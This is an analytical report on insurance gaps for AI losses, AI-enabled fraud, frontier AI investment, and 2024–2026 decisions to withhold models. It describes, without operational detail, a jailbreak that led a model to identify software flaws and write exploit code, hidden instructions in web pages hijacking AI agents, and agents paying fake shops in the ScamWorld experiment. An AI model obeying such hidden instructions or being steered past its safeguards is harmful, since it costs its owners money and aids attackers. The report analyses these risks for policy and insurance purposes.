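Brokers and lawyers seem to disagree about how serious the gaps in coverage for AI losses are, partly because they are talking about different policies. Lockton, a broker, wrote in its mid-2026 market update, *Carriers showing more discipline even as competition continues*, that it knew of no cyber or technology policy that excluded AI, and that a widespread need for special AI products "is not yet clear". Swiss Re thinks many AI incidents already fall under standard cyber wording, because that wording often counts an AI model as a computer system.

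The law firm Fenwick agrees that cyber policies are the most stable source of cover. In *The End of 'Silent AI'?* it warns mainly about gaps between policies, as insurers narrow each type of cover separately. Suppose a shop's chatbot gives a customer bad advice about a power tool and she is hurt. The shop's general liability policy would normally cover her claim, but not if CG 40 47 is attached. Cyber and professional policies usually exclude bodily injury, so the shop could hold all three policies and still have to pay the claim itself.

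The sources disagree about technology errors-and-omissions policies, which cover faulty software and services. Lockton knew of no AI exclusions in them, while Fenwick cites reports that some insurers decline to cover AI output or have begun to exclude AI errors. Lockton places these policies for clients, so it would probably have noticed widespread exclusions, but it could easily have missed a few insurers or a quietly narrowed definition. Lawyers such as Fenwick's see coverage disputes but also earn fees from them.

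John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said in October 2026 that a broad AI exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). He also described "very limited claim activity to date". Insurers are therefore excluding losses that they expect but have rarely paid for. With ransomware, by contrast, they cut back only after the claims had arrived.

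### Buying cover for an AI's mistakes

Specialist insurers now sell policies that explicitly cover some of what the exclusions remove. The oldest is Munich Re's aiSure, which has run since 2018. Munich Re pays if an AI system falls short of the performance its seller promised customers. Armilla, a start-up backed by insurers at Lloyd's, launched liability cover for AI errors in April 2025 and had raised its limit to $25 million by January 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million in cover for failures such as false output and leaked data, and ties its policy to a safety audit. Testudo, which began underwriting in January 2026, covers lawsuits over generative AI output, including claims of copyright infringement, defamation and injury.

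Insurers seldom publish prices for this cover. Munich Re bases its price on how much the customer uses the system. Testudo's chief executive told Ross that the company could quote a price within an hour from basic facts about the client's business, the AI model and its purpose. It can probably quote that quickly because there is little claims history to study.

The limits are small relative to the largest risks. AIUC's $50 million limit is less than half of the $120 million in cyber cover that Swiss Re says large American firms buy on average, and a thirtieth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors over pirated books. Testudo does not insure companies that develop AI systems or sell them as a service. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on insuring AI agents, argues that insurers could offer limits in the billions by 2030, but only if they agree on standards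 and share data on incidents.

The coverage insurers offer also doesn't match the AI incidents people report. Leung and colleagues cite a companion study of 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents from 2024 to 2026, in which deepfake fraud was the most frequent recent type. Only three of the insurance products they examined expressly covered it. Seven covered model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change from those in a model's training data, although the companion study recorded no incidents of it. Publicly reported incidents are a poor guide to insurance claims, however, since a bank may never announce that its model has become less accurate. Existing social engineering cover may also pay for deepfake fraud without naming it, in which case the count of three understates the protection available.

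### When a swindler deceives the AI

Cover is least certain when a fraudster deceives the firm's own AI agent. Social engineering cover is often worded for frauds that deceive a person. A cyber policy may require "unauthorized access" to a computer system, and Leung and colleagues note that it is debatable whether hidden instructions that hijack an AI model meet that test. Cover is even less certain when an agent simply pays a fake shop, as some did in the *ScamWorld* experiment, because nobody broke into a system.

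Armilla and AIUC both advertise cover for failures of AI agents, which might include such a payment. Testudo lists only harms to other people, so its cover would probably not replace a client's own stolen money.

This gap could slow the use of AI agents, even if no insurer intends that. If a firm's insurance covers losses when a clerk is fooled but not when an agent is, the firm has a reason to keep the clerk in charge of payments.

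### Fraud or other fears?

The ISO exclusions remove almost no coverage for fraud victims, because a general liability policy covers harm the policyholder does to others, not theft of the policyholder's own money.

Analysts quoted by Big "I" on the exclusions did see a new focus on deepfakes, but in the part of the policy that covers advertising injury. In such cases, someone accuses the policyholder of making the deepfake, for example by copying a singer's voice in an advertisement.

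Insurers seem more worried about the kinds of claims made in AI-related lawsuits, which rose 137% between 2024 and 2025 in Gallagher's count. Patent claims made up 11.9% of the cases, copyright claims 11.2%, and personal injury claims, which include privacy violations, 10.2%. A lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes told Insurance Journal that discrimination, consumer protection and misleading statements to investors were also common subjects. Some insurers of architects and engineers have also excluded AI from coverage, citing research on how often AI models make things up.

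Berkley's exclusion is the most relevant to fraud because it applies to a policyholder's failure to identify content that someone else made with AI. If an accountant sent a client's money to a fraudster after a call with a cloned voice, and the client sued, Berkley might use that clause to deny the accountant's claim. It could also deny a claim from directors whose shareholders sued them over a theft like Arup's. But the clause is one item in a long list, and no court has yet tested it.

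Insurers also fear that a single AI model could cause many claims at once. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a factory's AI inspection system that has a bad setting and passes an entire defective production run, leading to thousands of identical claims instead of one. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one client, but could not easily price an AI provider's mistake that hit many clients together.

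Leung and colleagues conclude that this is the only truly new problem for insurers among the hard cases they studied, and they found no product that covers it across an insurer's whole client base. The reinsurer Hannover Re has passed a similar risk to investors with a $35 million bond that pays out after a major cloud outage. A similar bond for AI losses would need an equally clear trigger, and nobody has agreed on one. Either fraud or an ordinary software update could cause such a loss.

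### Has missing cover delayed anything?

There is no well-documented case of a firm dropping or postponing an AI project because it could not insure it. Contractors offer the closest test of whether a lack of coverage slows adoption. Their standard policies are among those with the most filings for AI exclusions, and Trades Coverage found no replacement from ordinary state-licensed insurers. Yet in a survey of more than 1,000 industry leaders by ServiceTitan, which sells software to contractors, 38% of contractors reported a measurable effect of AI on their business in 2026, up from 17% in 2025.

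The survey shows that exclusions did not stop firms from adopting AI, but its timing makes it a weak test of whether they slowed adoption. An exclusion reaches a firm only when its policy renews, and if Kenneally is right, many firms have not noticed theirs, so the exclusions cannot have made them hesitate. Some may reconsider using AI after an insurer refuses a large claim.

Large firms have less reason than small ones to wait for insurance before starting AI projects. Suppose a project has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 million claim. The expected loss is $10,000 a year, and an insurer with a 53% loss ratio would charge about $19,000 to cover it. A company with $1 billion in revenue could go without the policy and save money on average. The same claim would bankrupt a firm with $500,000 in the bank, so if a lack of insurance delays AI projects, it should delay them at small firms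 first.

Competition also limits how far insurers can go in excluding AI. The lawyer who spoke to Insurance Journal thought that aggressive exclusions could make a policy less attractive, and that some insurers would charge extra for AI instead of excluding it. Weak demand for special AI insurance is further evidence against a serious shortage, since firms with projects stalled by a lack of cover would probably be asking their brokers for it. There is some demand from companies that sell AI. Armilla also offers a warranty on AI products, which vendors use to stand out when they sell to large firms, so some buyers evidently care who will pay if the AI fails.

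## Investment in frontier AI and decisions to hold back models, 2024 to 2026

Fraud has had no visible effect on investment in frontier AI, which reached record levels in late 2026. Concern about fraud did contribute to OpenAI's decision in 2024 not to release a voice-cloning tool. The US government and AI companies also held back several models in 2026, mostly citing hacking and national security. Fraud could still slow AI through new laws, although candidates in the 2026 US elections seem to have talked more about jobs, electricity bills and children than about fraud.

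### Record spending

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on data centres, chips and other capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). The four companies expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in all of 2026, nearly three times their 2024 total.

Much of this money goes to the chip designer Nvidia, which reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, about double that of a year earlier. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of it. On 19 November Anthropic, which makes Claude, completed the largest initial share sale on record, raising $81 billion, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

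These totals do not rule out an effect of fraud, because investment might have risen even faster without it. Changes in the cloud companies' spending plans are a better test, because unexpected harm from fraud should have lowered those plans. In January the companies expected to spend at least $640 billion in 2026, and by July they had raised that to between $720 billion and $745 billion. The only cut came in October, when Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering computing capacity. Some of the increase may reflect higher equipment prices, and the test would miss any fear of fraud that the companies had already allowed for in January.

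### What fraud could cost an investor

In 2025, people reported losing $893 million in FBI complaints that mentioned AI. The four cloud companies spent about that much every nine hours in the third quarter of 2026. Even the rough estimate of $8 billion for all American losses to AI-enabled fraud equals only three and a half days of their spending. Victims bore these losses, not the AI companies, so the fraud matters to investors only if it leads to lost customers, lawsuits, fines or restrictions on what the companies can sell.

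At the present scale of AI-enabled fraud, losing victims as customers would cost AI companies little. By Gallup's figures, about 1.8 million Americans lost money in 2025 to a scam that they thought had involved AI. If all of them had cancelled a $20 monthly subscription, AI companies would have lost about $430 million a year in revenue, which is what the cloud companies spend on capital projects in five hours. Most victims probably had no subscription to cancel.

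Suing would be difficult because a victim would first have to find out whose model had copied the voice or written the messages. If courts or new laws made AI companies repay the full $8 billion, the cost would be about 1% of the four companies' planned spending for 2026. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books and still raised $81 billion from investors. But repaying a single theft the size of Arup's could bankrupt a small firm that sells only voice cloning.

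Restrictions could do far more damage to a large company than fines. Suppose investors value an AI company at $500 billion and discount future profits at 10% a year. A $1 billion fine would reduce the company's value by 0.2%. A law that delayed all its future profits by a year would reduce its value by about 9%, or $45 billion. That is more than five times the estimated American losses to AI-enabled fraud in 2025.

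Delay doesn't always alarm shareholders, though. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. By the same arithmetic, a six-week delay to all profits would cost a company about 1% of its value, yet Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Investors may have approved of the caution. They may also have been reacting to weekend rumours, unconfirmed by Anthropic, that it had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. The shares had traded for less than two weeks, so one morning's price is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay.

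### What investors say worries them

Investors' main worry in 2026 was whether the spending would pay off. In August, Shaw (2026) asked in *As AI spend continues to soar* when investors would start to see rewards. Miller (2026) reported in *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* that the October results of Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Microsoft showed strong cloud growth and rising infrastructure costs. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, called demand "hot" and the spending "monstrous".

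Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) reports that high costs were pushing some of Microsoft's rivals to raise more money on the capital markets. Nvidia's shareholders had to consider who would run the company after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned, according to Open Magazine's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles To $115.8 Billion In Q3* (2026). Neither report leads with fraud.

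Companies' formal warnings to shareholders are harder to interpret. Some, like the National Bank of Canada's, come from likely victims of fraud, and firms also list many remote risks to protect themselves from lawsuits.

Fraud could still harm AI companies even though investors have not raised it as a concern. Investors could be misjudging a new risk, as cyber insurers did when they sold cheap, generous policies before ransomware claims arrived.

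### Voice Engine

On 29 March 2024, OpenAI announced Voice Engine, a model that could copy a person's voice from a 15-second recording. The company let a small group of partners use the model but did not release it to the public. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) gives the risk of misuse as the reason and says such risks were "especially top of mind in an election year".

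Fraud was probably part of OpenAI's reasoning. The company urged banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity, which makes sense only if it expected thieves to copy voices. But political deception may have mattered as much, since a fake call imitating President Biden had reached New Hampshire voters only two months earlier.

The partners had to get explicit consent from anyone whose voice they copied and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. OpenAI also watermarked the audio so that it could trace a clip's origin. Before any wide release, it wanted a way to check that speakers had agreed to the copying, and a list of prominent people whose voices the tool would not imitate.

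Meanwhile, OpenAI kept selling the same model without the cloning feature. Since November 2023, developers had been able to use it to read text aloud in six preset voices, each made from a 15-second sample by a professional actor (Willison, 2024). OpenAI therefore lost little by withholding the cloning tool. More than a year after the announcement, BGR reported that OpenAI still had not released it.

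Holding back Voice Engine did little to keep voice cloning from fraudsters, who could already use open-source tools such as OpenVoice and XTTSv2, according to BTW Media. It may have limited legitimate uses more. Doctors at a partner organisation used Voice Engine to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour, working from the audio of a video made for a school project. Patients elsewhere had to rely on other companies' tools.

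Judging by this comparison, fear of misuse delayed one company's product by at least a year but barely delayed voice cloning as a whole. When one developer voluntarily holds back a product, the technology slows only if rivals are well behind or do the same.

### The June order

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations that defend computer systems. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using either version. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone.

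The order cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way to get a model past its safeguards. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested eight other models, including some much weaker ones, and found that all of them could write the same demonstration.

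This account comes from the company that the order hurt, and the government may have had concerns that it did not share. Still, both sides were arguing about hacking. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and customers could use Fable 5 again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that checks requests, to block the Amazon researchers' technique. It stops the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often.

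The order cut off every customer's access to Fable 5 for almost three weeks. Anthropic's older models stayed available, and some US organisations got Mythos 5 back sooner, after the government gave its approval on 26 June. A government or laboratory restricting a release, the fifth route by which fraud could slow a technology, can therefore take effect within days.

### GPT-5.6 and the November pause

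OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, according to an October 2026 article on Lawfare, a website about national security law. The article treats this request and the Anthropic order as parts of a licensing system that exists in practice but not in law. The reason for the request is hard to check because, as of early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about its framework for testing models, according to The Information, a technology news site.

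On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described three separate measures, which some news reports merged into one.

- Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models need.
- It had limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.
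- It had delayed the training of its next model, mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) from theft and to improve its alignment, or how well it follows human intentions and values.

Fraud could have been a reason only for the first, because the other two concern theft of the model and the model's own behaviour. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes fears of misuse by "bad actors" and of unauthorised actions by the model, such as hacking. A misuse classifier could in principle detect scams, but the examples of misuse in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) are cyberattacks and biological weapons.

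Amodei's earlier statements follow the same pattern. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) names loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption as risks. In June he proposed mandatory tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

| Decision | What it held back | Stated reason | Part played by fraud |
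|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2024 | Public release of Voice Engine | Misuse of copied voices, especially in an election year | Probably some |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | General release of Mythos 5 | Its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | None named |
| US government, June 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | National security | None named |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Full first release of GPT-5.6 | A government request | Unknown |
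| Anthropic, November 2026 | General release of new frontier models | Misuse, chiefly hacking and biological weapons | None named, but possible |

### Why hacking outranks fraud

AI companies know that fraudsters use their models. Trent (2026) notes in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 covered fraud as well as hacking and surveillance. Yet Anthropic did not give fraud as a reason to hold back a model that year.

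After the June order, Anthropic proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks that helps explain why. It considers how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then needs, and how easily others can find the technique. Scams would score low on the first criterion, because a scammer who wants fluent Portuguese or a sympathetic reply can get it from last year's chatbot or from a free model on a home computer. Keeping the newest model from the public would barely hinder scammers, but it might make a real difference to hackers, since Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts.

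This could change if a new model became much better at the parts of a scam that still need skilled people, such as the final stage, which managers in Gressel's study kept for their best staff. A model that could reliably do this work would give its developer a stronger reason to delay its release.

The stated reasons may also be incomplete. Trent argues that warnings of catastrophe are marketing for Anthropic, and that slowing frontier development would protect the companies already at the frontier. A company that calls its model too good at hacking also advertises the model's capability, but no company would want to be known for making the best tool for scams. Public statements therefore probably understate concern about fraud a little. But the government had no such marketing motive, and as far as anyone knows its June order was also about hacking.

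### Scams in the 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 after a campaign in which AI became a prominent issue. Johnson describes a broad voter backlash against AI, data centres and Silicon Valley's influence on policy. According to the law firm WilmerHale, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Scams and deepfakes seem to have played a smaller part.

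Even the larger issues may not have changed many votes. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, judged that AI decided few contests outside some local races and ballot measures. But it thought the election result had made strong AI legislation much more likely. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, had said in September that regulating AI would be a top priority.

Bills on AI-enabled fraud mostly do not regulate AI companies. The AI Fraud Deterrence Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House in November 2025, would raise the penalties for people who use AI to commit fraud. Amodei's outline for a federal law on frontier AI has five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on using AI to build better AI, and control over the pace of development (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI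 guardrails in new essay*). Neither proposal would hold back a model because people might use it for fraud.

### Could fraud slow AI through the law?

The argument that fraud could slow AI deployment begins with voters, who can want a technology restricted while still using it. About 15 million Americans lost money to some kind of deception in 2025, far more than have knowingly suffered from an AI-assisted hack. Many of them use chatbots and will keep using them. A law would bind every company at once, including those whose customers are content, whereas OpenAI's decision to hold back Voice Engine left rivals free to offer the same thing.

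Governments can also act quickly after one vivid case. The FCC ruled on AI voices within weeks of the fake Biden call. The Commerce Department issued its order three days after Anthropic released its models, because of a jailbreak that the company considered minor.

Liability could have a similar effect without any new ban. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, and that he opposes any federal law that would weaken that liability. If a court decided that reasonable care included checking a speaker's consent before copying a voice, every voice-cloning firm would have to add that check or risk lawsuits. The EU's new payment rules will make online platforms repay banks for some scams, and lawmakers could one day extend that duty to AI companies.

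The case against a slowdown is that legislators have little reason to restrict frontier AI to stop scams. They can require consent for cloned voices, make banks refund victims or require automated callers to identify themselves as machines, but these rules apply to particular products, or to banks and phone companies. Licensing the most capable models would affect frontier AI, but it would do little against scammers who are content with older models.

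People who want strong rules for frontier models also tend to treat deception as a separate subject. Mowshowitz, for example, would let federal law override state laws on deepfakes, content labels and child safety, which he regards as ordinary regulation, but not state laws on frontier models. Any federal bill would also need President Trump's signature. States have led on AI regulation, and differing state rules on cloned voices would burden small voice companies more than the makers of frontier models.

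Congress passed laws in response to earlier epidemics of phone cloning, spam and robocalls, and none of them visibly slowed the technology. The 900-number rules are the exception, because they hurt honest firms as well as crooked ones. An AI law could do similar harm if it held developers liable for every scam involving their models, however careful they had been, but Amodei's outline would divide responsibility according to fault.

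Fraud is more likely to win votes for a law that legislators write for other reasons. A member of Congress who wants mandatory testing because of hacking may find it easier to tell voters about a mother tricked into paying bail for a son who was at work. In that case, the other fears would be the main cause of the delay, and fraud would at most make it happen sooner.

Officials would probably treat a theft that was also a hack as a security failure of the model, as they did with the Amazon researchers' report. If instructions hidden in web pages made thousands of AI agents send their owners' money to criminals in one morning, officials could order the developer to withdraw the model the same week.
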